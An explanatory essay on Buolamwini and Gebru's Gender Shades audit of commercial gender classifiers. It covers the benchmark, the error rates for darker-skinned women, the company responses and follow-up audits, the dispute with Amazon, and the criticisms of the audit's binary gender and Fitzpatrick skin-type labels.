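# Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades audit: its influence on AI fairness research and the criticisms of it

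## The 2018 Gender Shades audit: what was tested and what was found

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then of Microsoft Research, audited commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. As outsiders, they could test the products' outputs but could not see the code or training data. All three products made most of their mistakes on women with darker skin. On the paper's fifth anniversary, the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* counted more than 3,400 citations and noted the paper's use in lawsuits and in campaigns against face recognition. Critics have disputed the paper's labels for gender and skin, and the lessons that others drew from it about policing.

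The project began in 2016, after Buolamwini had trouble with face detection software, which only has to find a face in an image. She also ran her speaker photograph from a TED talk through products from leading companies. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page, some found no face and others labelled her male. Her MIT master's thesis, *Gender Shades* (2017), examined the problem. Alongside it, she founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which publicises bias in AI and builds tools for detecting it. She calls what the group opposes "the coded gaze", meaning the priorities and prejudices that people build into technology, often without noticing.

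### Gender classification is not face recognition

Facial analysis software infers traits such as gender or age from a face, without determining who the person is. Gender Shades tested only one facial analysis task, gender classification, which labels a face "female" or "male". Face recognition matches a face to a known person, either one-to-one, as when a phone checks its owner's face (verification), or against a database, as when a police officer searches for a suspect (identification).

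The audit tested gender classification. It could not have tested face recognition, which requires a second photograph of each person to match against the first. News coverage often confused the two. Gbekevi, Vela Achu and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Gender Misclassification on Face Recognition Accuracy*, trace much of the public concern about face recognition to reports of high error rates in gender classification, and note that many people objected to the conflation. Buolamwini and Gebru listed verification and identification as subjects for future work, but their introduction dwells on police searches and wrongful accusations, which may have added to the confusion.

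### What earlier tests had measured

Researchers already knew that face recognition software worked better on some groups than on others. Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*, tested six algorithms, three of them commercial, on mugshots from a Florida sheriff's office. They set each algorithm to accept one false match in a thousand and counted how many true matches it found. The best commercial system found 89.5% of true matches for women and 94.4% for men, and 88.7% for Black people and 94.4% for White people. It also did worse on people aged 18 to 30 than on older people. But Klare and colleagues sorted the photographs by one trait at a time, so they had no result for Black women.

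The main evidence on gender classification came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Ngan and Grother (2015), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, ran nine algorithms on about 950,000 visa photographs and mugshots. Every algorithm was less accurate on women, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. NIST also split men and women by age and found that accuracy for women fell steeply past 50. It split them by country too, as a rough stand-in for ethnicity, but none of the fourteen places was in Africa or the Caribbean, and NIST did not record skin colour.

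Gender Shades filled that gap with an intersectional evaluation, which reports results for combinations of traits, such as darker-skinned women, rather than for each trait alone. Buolamwini took the idea from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued that courts that consider race and gender separately can miss discrimination against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Similarly, a system's average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for one group.

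### Building the benchmark

Buolamwini and Gebru first checked whether an existing benchmark, a fixed set of labelled examples used to test and compare systems, was suitable for their audit. They classified faces by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-point dermatological scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). They preferred it to race because people of one race can differ widely in skin colour and because racial categories vary between countries. They also chose it because default camera settings tend to favour lighter skin, and badly exposed faces are harder for software to analyse.

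One of the two authors assigned a skin type to each person in two datasets. IJB-A, a US government benchmark for face recognition, contained 500 public figures. Adience, a benchmark for gender and age classification, had 2,194 people whose photographs were clear enough to label. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Lighter people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Only 22 people in IJB-A, or 4.4%, were darker women, so a gender classifier that mislabeled all of them and no one else would still be 95.6% accurate on that dataset.

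Buolamwini and her co-author, Timnit Gebru, built their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), from official portraits of parliamentarians. These are public figures, and government websites post their pictures under permissive licences. The countries were chosen to provide a fair share of women and a wide range of skin colour. Rwanda had the highest proportion of women of any parliament in the world, and Senegal and South Africa came next among African countries. Iceland, Finland and Sweden also ranked high and supplied lighter-skinned faces. The benchmark contains 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

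Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled every portrait for gender and skin type, and a board-certified surgical dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The annotators inferred gender from the person's name, title, a prefix such as Mr or Ms, and appearance in the photograph, without asking the parliamentarians. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that two labels cannot adequately represent gender and leave out transgender identities, but the products offered only those two. Critics later returned to the use of binary labels. The audit merged six skin types into two groups partly because an annotator working from a photograph can easily be one type off.

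Comparing the thesis with the published paper gives a rough check on how much the labelling affected the results. For the thesis, a single annotator without dermatological training labelled the portraits and counted 596 darker faces, compared with 589 in the paper. The finding about darker women is the most robust, since their error rates differ by little more than a point between the two versions. Some other figures changed more. Microsoft's error rate for darker men rose from 1.7% in the thesis to 6.0% in the paper, and Face++'s rate for lighter women fell from 9.9% to 6.0%.

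### The error rates

Buolamwini tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in April and May 2017, using the default settings, as a busy developer might. She included Microsoft and IBM because they were large sellers of machine learning services, and Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asia and from the West each did better on their own populations. None of the companies documented its training data or its gender classifier's accuracy on any standard benchmark.

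The error rate is the share of a group's faces that received the wrong label. The error gap is the highest group error rate minus the lowest.

| Group | Faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All faces | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
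| Error gap (points) | | 20.8 | 33.8 | 34.4 |

IBM's software mislabelled about 94 of the 271 darker women, 38 of the 318 darker men, 21 of the 296 lighter women and 1 of the 385 lighter men. Darker women were 21% of the faces but accounted for 61% of the 154 errors. A customer who saw only the overall error rate of 12.1% would have expected about one mistake in eight faces, whoever the users were.

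Splitting the results by gender or skin type alone would also have hidden how high the error rate was for darker women. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker faces, both well below the 34.7% for darker women. That rate is also higher than adding the separate gender and skin-type gaps would predict. IBM's error rate was 6.8 points higher for lighter women than for lighter men, and 11.7 points higher for darker men than for lighter men. Adding both gaps to the rate for lighter men gives about 19% for darker women, and the actual rate was nearly twice that. For Microsoft, the same calculation gives about 8%, compared with an actual rate of 20.8%.

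IBM was the only company to return a confidence score with each label. Its scores were close to 1 for lighter faces and ranged from roughly 0.75 to 1 for darker women. A customer could therefore have caught some of the mistakes by discarding labels that scored below a chosen threshold. Microsoft and Face++ returned only "female" or "male", so their customers could not do this.

These rates are from spring 2017, and the companies' later versions did better. But the pattern also appears in other classifiers and on another set of photos. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes an open-source classifier, trained without the PPB, whose disparities resembled those Buolamwini and Gebru found. On MORPH, a separate face dataset, that classifier and the commercial ones from Amazon and Microsoft were all least accurate on African-American women.

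### Bad photographs, or something else?

An obvious objection was that the software's errors might have come from poor photographs rather than from the appearance of the people in them. About 570 of the 589 darker faces in the PPB came from the three African parliaments, and the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform in pose.

Buolamwini and Gebru used the South African portraits to test whether photographic differences between parliaments explained the errors. These portraits matched the European ones in resolution, had the most consistent pose and lighting of the six sets, and included 91 lighter and 346 darker faces. The gap in error rates did not shrink within this one parliament, as it should have if photographic differences were the cause. Error rates for darker South African women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, while all three had error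 rates of zero for lighter South African women.

The check is good, but its sample is small. Only 27 of the South Africans were lighter women, and a classifier with a true error rate of 10% would still have about a one-in-seventeen chance of classifying all 27 correctly. Even 10% is far below the error rates for darker women, so differences between the parliaments' photographs do not account for the gap.

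The cause remains open, and "Gender Shades" is more careful about it than many accounts of the paper are. It says that darker skin alone may not be responsible, since it may go along with "facial geometries or gender display norms" that were rare in the training data, such as the way women wear their hair. Face++ mislabelled about a third of darker women but only 0.7% of darker men, which is hard to explain if dark skin by itself causes the errors. But a classifier that labels a face male whenever it is hard to classify would produce the same figures, because it would be right about the men by default, so the error rates cannot show which explanation is correct.

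Buolamwini concluded in her thesis that representation in the training data, the usual explanation for such errors, may not be the only factor. She also tested a fourth classifier, a research system associated with the Adience dataset, in which lighter women and lighter men are about equally common. It still mislabelled 31.3% of lighter women in the PPB, but only 0.3% of lighter men. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) used photographs cropped to exclude the hair to rule out hair length as the main cause, and pointed instead to differences in the structure of the lips, eyes and cheeks. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a finding by the researcher Muthukumar that skin type has very little effect on the classifier's decision. If that is right, "skin-type bias" is a poor description of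 the cause, even though the audit correctly identified who is affected.

### Two swapped labels in the results tables

The names of two measures, the true positive rate (TPR) and the positive predictive value (PPV), appear to be swapped in the paper's tables. In standard usage, the TPR for men is the share of men whom the software labels male, and the PPV is the share of "male" labels that are correct.

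Microsoft's South African results make the swap easy to see. The software labelled all 192 darker men correctly, so their TPR should be 100%. It also called some of the 154 darker women men. The printed error rate of 23.8% would put that number at about 37, but the thesis figures imply exactly 36, with three faces that the software failed to detect. The "male" label therefore went to 192 men and 36 women, and the PPV should be

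192 / (192 + 36) = 84.2%.

The paper gives these two numbers the other way round, with 100% as the PPV and 84.2% as the TPR. Its text supports the reading that the labels are swapped, because it takes a high "TPR" for women to mean that a "female" label is likely to be correct, which is what PPV measures. The false positive rates need the same caution, since the 15.8% printed for darker South African women is the share of "male" labels that were wrong (36 out of 228), not a false positive rate in the usual sense.

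The headline error rates are unaffected, because Buolamwini and Gebru calculated them as 100% minus the figure they called PPV, which is in fact the share of each group that the software labelled correctly. Ngan and Grother had used the same accuracy measure at NIST.

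## The follow-up audits and how companies responded

Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies about their results before making them public. This resembled coordinated vulnerability disclosure in computer security, in which a researcher who finds a flaw warns the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. A company that knows the publication date has a reason to act before it.

Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then at the University of Toronto, later described the audit process in *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019). By their account, the auditors documented the errors, then sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 19 December 2017 with the company names removed. The companies had about seven weeks to respond before the *New York Times* reported the findings on 9 February 2018 and linked to the full paper, which named them. Buolamwini also published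 IBM's response, which contained results from an updated version of its software.

Some earlier audits had kept the companies anonymous, and others had named only one. Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several rivals puts more pressure on each, because once one company fixes its product, the others look worse. The auditors tested the products as ordinary customers, which lowered their risk of breaking the companies' terms of service or US anti-hacking law.

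### The re-test of August 2018

All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, along with products from two companies that the first audit had left out. They added Amazon because police were using its Rekognition software, and Kairos, a small face recognition firm, because its founder had responded publicly to Gender Shades.

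| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2018 | Error gap, 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% | 31.4 |

Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women in the new versions, but all five products still made the most mistakes on them. IBM's total errors on the benchmark fell by almost two thirds, but the share involving darker-skinned women rose from 61% to about 82%, or about 46 of roughly 56 errors. Microsoft's software mislabelled about four darker-skinned women.

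The results also weakened the objection about poor photographs, since Microsoft and Face++ removed most of their errors on the same portraits. The error rates leave out faces that the software failed to detect, so they could understate the problem for any group whose faces it often missed.

### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the audit had prompted the three companies to act. The best evidence is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. Microsoft attributed its improvement to new training data covering more skin tones, genders and ages. VentureBeat reported Microsoft's claim that error rates had fallen by up to 20 times for people with darker skin and by nine times for women. IBM Research's chief scientist, Ruchir Puri, said he answered Buolamwini's email "pretty much right away" (O'Brien,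 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*). Raji and Buolamwini found little comment from Face++ in English-language sources and did not search Chinese ones.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had run the benchmark on either product in 2017, so Amazon's 31.4% might already have been an improvement. Raji and Buolamwini concede that they cannot say how fast the two companies were improving. Amazon is a partial exception. Buolamwini emailed its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018, and Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* describes a retest a couple of months later that found no improvement. But Microsoft and Face++ had needed more than six months to improve.

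Two companies are also a very small comparison group, and the auditors did not pick them at random. The founder of Kairos knew about Gender Shades and took it seriously, yet the company's software still mislabelled more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Perhaps a company has to be named in the results before it acts, or perhaps a small firm needed more time.

The companies could also have tuned their software to the test. Raji and Buolamwini say that nobody had shared the benchmark with any company between the two audits. But the 2018 paper explained how to rebuild it from government websites, and IBM tested its software on its own replica. A company that trained on those portraits, or similar ones, could have scored well without its software working any better on other people. Ruling this out would require a test on different photographs.

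### The dispute over Amazon's Rekognition

Amazon criticized the re-test the day after it came out in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), set out the company's objections in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He argued that Rekognition's facial analysis and face recognition are separate features with different technology and training data, so a test of one cannot measure the other. The researchers had invited this objection by writing of exposing weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products" when they had tested only gender classification.

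Wood also complained that the researchers had not stated a confidence threshold and had tested a version of Rekognition that predated major improvements made in November 2018. AWS had run two tests of its own on the newer version. In the first, Rekognition classified the gender of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and AWS found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. In the second, AWS compared parliamentary portraits with a database of a million images and got no false matches at a 99% threshold.

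The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, raised similar objections in its *Note to Press*, but aimed many of them at journalists. It accepted that some facial analysis systems had been less accurate on darker and female faces. It complained that newspapers had presented this as a fault in face recognition and had linked it to policing without evidence that police had any substantial use for gender classification. It also pointed out that Kairos had updated its software in October 2018, so neither newly audited product was still on sale in the form the researchers had tested.

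According to WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*, Buolamwini replied on Medium that companies should check every system that analyses faces, and doubted that a company with one biased face product would have others free of bias. Her doubt is a good reason to test face recognition, and later evidence supported it for the industry in general. *Actionable Auditing, Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) cites a NIST study of 189 algorithms, which found that in one-to-one matching, some produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African-American faces as for White ones. Neither her argument nor these figures show how Rekognition would perform, and Wood had said that nobody could download it for testing outside AWS.

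Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises the rest of her reply. She argued that Amazon had disclosed too little about its test data for outsiders to judge whether the software was biased. Wood had listed the ethnic groups in the gender test but gave no error rates. For the matching test, he reported the false matches but not how many true matches the high threshold had missed. In response to the charge that she had used an old version, Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new one. She also said that police could use gender classification to narrow a search.

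A few months later, in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), Buolamwini told Congress about an investigation by the news site The Intercept, which found that IBM had equipped New York police to search video for people by hair colour, skin tone and facial hair. This is a police use of facial analysis, though not of gender classification in particular.

AI researchers defended Buolamwini in an open letter in late March 2019. Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner* reported 26 signatories on 3 April, among them Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Later that month, Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reported about 45. The signatories rejected Wood's sharp separation of the two technologies and argued that bias in one is cause for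 concern about the other, especially where police use it. They noted that IBM and Microsoft had reproduced the original findings and used them to improve their products. They asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police because the laws and safeguards that Amazon said it supported did not yet exist.

### What a confidence threshold does

Amazon and ITIF had a point about confidence thresholds. Raji and Buolamwini counted whichever gender label the software scored higher, however low that score was. In its documentation, Amazon advised customers to discard gender labels scoring below 99% wherever a mistake could harm someone.

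When IBM ran its replica of the audit and counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found 16.97%. ITIF cited both figures to argue that the researchers had exaggerated the problem, but wrongly attributed the 16.97% to Gender Shades.

The lower rate does not mean that the software labelled more women correctly. Suppose that it mislabels 17 of 100 women and that a threshold then discards 42 of its answers, including 15 of the wrong ones. Two of the remaining 58 answers are wrong, an error rate of 3.4%. But the software now labels only 56 women correctly, down from 83. These numbers are invented, because IBM's error rate does not show how many answers the company discarded.

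A confidence threshold can also hide a disparity. In the 2017 audit, IBM's confidence scores were lower for darker women than for lighter faces. A 99% cut-off on scores like those would discard far more answers for darker women, and the published error rates would not show it. A full report would give both the error rate and the share of discarded answers for each group.

How customers use the software matters too. Buolamwini pointed out that a system can be confident and wrong, and cited NIST research showing that users often keep the default settings. Amazon told police to use a 99% confidence threshold for face recognition, but the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a Rekognition customer, told the news site Gizmodo: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it used the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

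### A second benchmark: CelebSET

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark called CelebSET from 1,600 pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups in Gender Shades. Each celebrity had ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures. In October 2019 they used the benchmark to test products from Microsoft and Amazon, which earlier audits had named, and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. The products had to find the face, guess gender and age, detect a smile and name the celebrity.

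| Company | Gender: accuracy | Gender: gap (points) | Age: accuracy | Age: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 99.94% | 0.25 | 74.09% | 29.47 |
| Amazon | 99.75% | 0.50 | 58.40% | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | 85.97% | 19.10 | 55.24% | 11.21 |

Each group has 400 pictures, so Microsoft's gender gap is one photograph and Amazon's is two. Microsoft's small gap makes it unlikely that the company had merely tuned its software to the parliamentarians' portraits. But CelebSET may have been an easy test, because it is a small set of frequently photographed people, taken from a public dataset that the companies could have used for training.

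Amazon's result fits Wood's claim that the newer version was much better, though it can't be compared directly with the 31.4-point gap of 2018 because the benchmark changed. The result also complicates the argument that publicly naming companies leads them to improve, because Amazon released its update after Buolamwini's email to Bezos but two months before it was publicly named in the re-test. The email might have prompted the update, or Amazon might have planned it anyway.

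The researchers counted an age guess as correct if it was within eight years. Both Microsoft and Amazon did worst on darker women, by about 29 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that outsiders have tested in public. The age results support this less than they appear to, because Clarifai had the smallest age gap of the three although nobody had audited it before, and because guessing age is a harder task, which leaves more room for groups to differ. The groups also differed in age, from an average of 32 for lighter women to 41 for darker men, and Raji and colleagues warn that this could explain part of some gaps.

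By then, software from two of the companies in the earlier audits had become harder to test. IBM had removed the face features from its public service in September 2019, a month before the CelebSET test, and Kairos had put its products behind an expensive paywall. Raji and colleagues accept that these changes rightly kept developers away from flawed software, but business customers might still have been using it where auditors could no longer test it. Microsoft, by contrast, had committed in 2018 to letting independent testers examine its service for bias.

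IBM's attempt to fix its data raised a problem of consent. In early 2019 it released Diversity in Faces, a collection of a million images meant to help researchers build fairer systems. The images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and neither the people in them nor those who uploaded them had agreed to their use in face recognition research.

### Auditing as a research practice

Gender Shades and its re-test gave other researchers a method they could copy. When the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* republished the re-test in December 2022, Raji and Buolamwini added a warning that companies may improve their systems only for the groups and tasks an audit covers.

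By then auditing had become a field of its own, with few agreed standards. For their 2022 paper *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that carried out algorithmic audits or did closely related work. They surveyed 152 people from that group and interviewed ten industry leaders. They found that audits were so poorly defined that outsiders could hardly verify a company's claim to have passed one.

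Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended that the law require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards and to disclose the main findings for peer review. Such a law would address the problem that IBM and Kairos had exposed, since Buolamwini's audits had depended on companies selling access to anyone who paid. They also wanted companies to tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, auditors to involve those most at risk of harm, and harms to be reported through a standard system. Finally, they proposed that auditors be formally evaluated, and possibly accredited.

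Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on other industries, where auditors have depended on the companies they examined to select them, pay them or give them access, and where nondisclosure agreements have let companies decide which findings to release. Buolamwini and Gebru did not need any company's permission to test its software or publish the results.

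## The gender and skin-type labels: criticisms, replies and later benchmarks

Gender Shades calculated every error rate by comparing a product's answers with labels that people had assigned from photographs and, for gender, names and titles. Critics disputed the gender labels, the skin-type labels and the four groups the auditors made from them.

### Can anyone read gender from a face?

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined 58 papers on gender classification published between 1995 and 2017 in prominent pattern recognition journals and conferences. Keyes looked for three assumptions: that there are only two genders, that a person's gender cannot change, and that gender shows in the body. The first appeared in 94.8% of the papers, the second in 72.4% and the third in 60.3%. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a picture tagged as female showed "a man in a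 wig", and did not consider that the person might be transgender.

Keyes argues that, for transgender people, gender is something a person knows about themselves and differs from what others assumed at birth. A classifier relies only on appearance, so adding transgender people to the training data would not solve the problem, because the software would still assign a gender without the person's input. A fixed list of labels also could not cover every non-binary gender.

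Keyes also worried about proposed uses of gender classifiers. Some researchers had suggested installing them at the doors of bathrooms and changing rooms to alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender entered. The operator might then demand identification or call the police. Keyes rejected the defense that every system makes some mistakes and that transgender people are a small group, arguing that errors falling mainly on one group are discrimination. Keyes argued that designers should avoid the technology altogether and ask whether they need to know a customer's gender.

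Keyes was criticising the task, not Gender Shades. Keyes cites the finding that classifiers do badly on darker-skinned women as a reason to expect that transgender women of colour will be harmed most. Keyes also asks for a full audit using pictures of racially diverse transgender people, to show how inaccurate the software is.

The argument still matters for Gender Shades, because scoring a label as right or wrong assumes that there is a right answer. Buolamwini and Gebru also concluded that companies should close the error gaps between women and men and between darker and lighter faces, which would require companies to improve software that Keyes doesn't want anyone to build.

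### Error rates for transgender people

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) carried out part of the audit that Keyes wanted. They first studied ten commercial services, eight of which classified gender, all using two labels. They then collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags, and ran them through four of the services. They treated the hashtag as the correct label, so each label came from the person who posted the photograph.

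| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

The other three hashtags were #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. Scheuerman and colleagues assigned these an accuracy of 0% because the products had no label that could be correct.

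Microsoft's software mislabelled 2 of the 350 pictures tagged #man and 95 of the 350 tagged #transman. In the August 2018 re-test, its error rate for darker women had been only 1.5%. The portraits and the Instagram pictures are too different to compare directly, but Microsoft had not fixed the problem for everyone.

The hashtags are imperfect labels. Many people used more than one, and some of the men tagged #man may be transgender, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. People who post under #transman may also differ from transgender men in general. The researchers sorted the pictures by hashtag, so they reported no separate figure for transgender women of colour, the group Keyes was most worried about.

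A binary gender label can also hide the software's uncertainty. Clarifai's service scored a picture of a young woman beside a statue as 0.500002 likely to be female and 0.49997 likely to be male. A developer who used only the winning label would not know that the two scores were almost equal.

Scheuerman and colleagues cite interviews by Foad Hamidi and colleagues, who found widespread concern among transgender people about the software's effects on safety, liberty and emotional wellbeing. Some interviewees also said that a correct label could be affirming for transgender men and women. That complicates Keyes's case a little, though the software has no correct label for people whose gender is not among its options.

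Scheuerman and colleagues reached much the same conclusion as Keyes. They wanted companies to drop gender classification and use more specific labels, such as "long hair" or "make-up", according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019). Their later work moved away from error rates. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, by Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, examined how the image databases behind facial analysis define race and gender. *Auto Essentialism*, by Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021), placed the treatment of gender in facial analysis within the history of colonialism.

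### The replies, and Microsoft's retreat

In the paper and the project's FAQ, Buolamwini and Gebru call the two-label view of gender "reductionist" but note that it came from the products they audited. They add that the companies never documented whether their labels referred to gender identity or biological sex.

This is a good defence of the test, because outsiders can fairly hold a company to its own categories, and a parliamentarian's name and title are better evidence of the gender that person lives as than a face alone. It is a weaker defence of the call to close the error gaps, because that call assumes the software is worth improving.

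By 2019 Buolamwini had adopted much of the criticism. In May, she told a congressional committee, citing Keyes and Scheuerman, that labelling faces by race and gender can make social categories look like natural facts and deprive people of the choice to identify themselves. In June, she told another committee that binary labels may "systematically erase" transgender and non-binary people.

The June testimony also described transgender drivers whom Uber's identity check had repeatedly locked out of their accounts. One former driver reported more than 100 checks in 18 months. Buolamwini calls the extra time and effort this demands the "exclusion overhead". But Uber's check is face recognition, because it compares a new photograph with the driver's profile, so removing gender labels from facial analysis software would not fix the problem. Buolamwini noted that nobody had systematic figures on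 how often face recognition fails for transgender people.

In the 2020 CelebSET paper, Raji and colleagues, including Buolamwini and Gebru, went further. They wrote that gender classification can do harm even when the label is correct, because it can promote stereotypes and leaves out people who fit neither category. They warned that audits should not "normalize tasks that are inherently harmful", and said that reducing the error gaps in this task might not be the most ethical aim. Buolamwini and Gebru thus helped make one of the most direct criticisms of the task they had chosen for Gender Shades, although they tested gender classification again in the same paper.

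Microsoft eventually gave up gender classification, which it planned to retire in 2023. The Algorithmic Justice League quotes its decision not to support a general-purpose system that "purports to infer emotional states, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair, and makeup". Poor accuracy on the audited groups is an unlikely reason, since Microsoft's software had labelled nearly every CelebSET picture correctly. The objection to classifying gender at all is a more plausible reason, but it can hardly be the whole explanation, because the decision covered so many other features. These included hair and make-up, which Scheuerman and colleagues had suggested as replacements for gender labels.

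### Skin type from a photograph

Dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale to predict how skin reacts to sunlight and to judge the risk of skin cancer. They normally determine a patient's skin type by asking how easily the patient burns and tans. The annotators of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB) had only photographs, so they could not ask these questions or use a spectrophotometer to measure the light reflected by the skin.

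Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged this and also that the scale favours lighter skin. Three of its six types can apply to people perceived as White, which leaves fairly coarse categories for the rest of the world. They chose countries at opposite ends of the scale to keep their two groups distinct.

Merging the six skin types into two groups hid higher error rates among some darker-skinned women. Buolamwini told Congress that the error rate reached 47% for women of some darker skin types, compared with 34.7% in the worst result for darker women as a whole. An error rate of 47% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The choice of countries also limits what the results can show, because the benchmark includes no parliaments from Asia, Latin America or the Middle East.

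In the project's Q&A, Buolamwini and Gebru say they preferred skin type to race because they wanted "as objective a measure as possible". Later research has cast doubt on how objective such labels are.

*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) compared photographs with readings from a device that measures skin tone directly. The apparent lightness of the same person's skin varied considerably from photograph to photograph. Fitzpatrick types predicted the measured skin tone poorly, even when they came from the standard medical questionnaire.

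Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, found that how much people agreed when labeling skin tone depended on details of the procedure, such as the order in which the scale appeared. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, pointed out that a scale from light to dark does not capture hue, and proposed also measuring how red or yellow skin looks.

Random labelling mistakes in Gender Shades would put some darker women in the lighter group and some lighter women in the darker one. That would usually make the gap between the groups look smaller, so it cannot easily explain the large gaps the audit found. A more serious possibility is that poor lighting made some people look darker and also made the software more likely to misclassify them. The best evidence against this is that the gap persisted in the South African portraits, which were evenly lit. The broad finding therefore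 holds, but small differences between neighbouring skin types are not very reliable.

The labels also changed between the team's own benchmarks. Gender Shades counted type III as lighter. For CelebSET, Raji and colleagues began with "Black" and "White" labels from celebrity fan websites, then chose darker faces from types III to VI and lighter faces from types I to III. A type III celebrity could therefore belong to either group, depending on the website's label. They conceded that these ethnicity labels are tied to vague racial categories.

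Even a perfect skin-tone label would not show that skin tone causes the errors. Muthukumar found that the lips, eyes and cheeks matter more than skin tone, and Scheuerman and colleagues see this as a sign that classifiers may rely on stereotypes about make-up.

The evidence on face recognition differs from the evidence on gender classification, but the two are compatible because the tasks are different. Buolamwini cited a government-backed test of 11 commercial face recognition systems in which skin reflectance affected accuracy more than any other factor studied. The systems also took longer to process darker-skinned people.

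### Four groups and intersectionality

Gender Shades took from Crenshaw the idea of looking at combined groups, but her concept of intersectionality also concerns how systems of power combine to shape people's lives. A table of error rates shows little about who has to use a product or what happens to them when it fails. Raji and colleagues concede this. They write that an auditor measuring fairness between groups has to reduce each person to a category, which loses the differences in experience that Crenshaw wanted to bring out.

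They give an example of a bias that their own error rates could not show, because their benchmark of 80 celebrities was split evenly between the groups. The products they tested could also name celebrities, which meant that someone had to choose whom to include. Among the names whose ethnicity they could trace, 74.5% on Clarifai's list were White and 8.2% were Black. On their estimate of Microsoft's list, 37.3% were White and 21.1% were Black.

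Adding more groups helps only up to a point. Dividing PPB by six skin types, two genders and three age bands would make 36 groups averaging 35 faces each, so one mistake would change a group's error rate by almost three percentage points. No set of groups covers every trait, either. Raji and colleagues warn that a developer could raise the scores for darker men on CelebSET by improving accuracy only for older darker men.

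### Consent and later benchmarks

Finer labels require more information about people and more pictures of groups that are underrepresented in existing collections. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru set aside the question of consent and did not ask the parliamentarians for permission to use their portraits.

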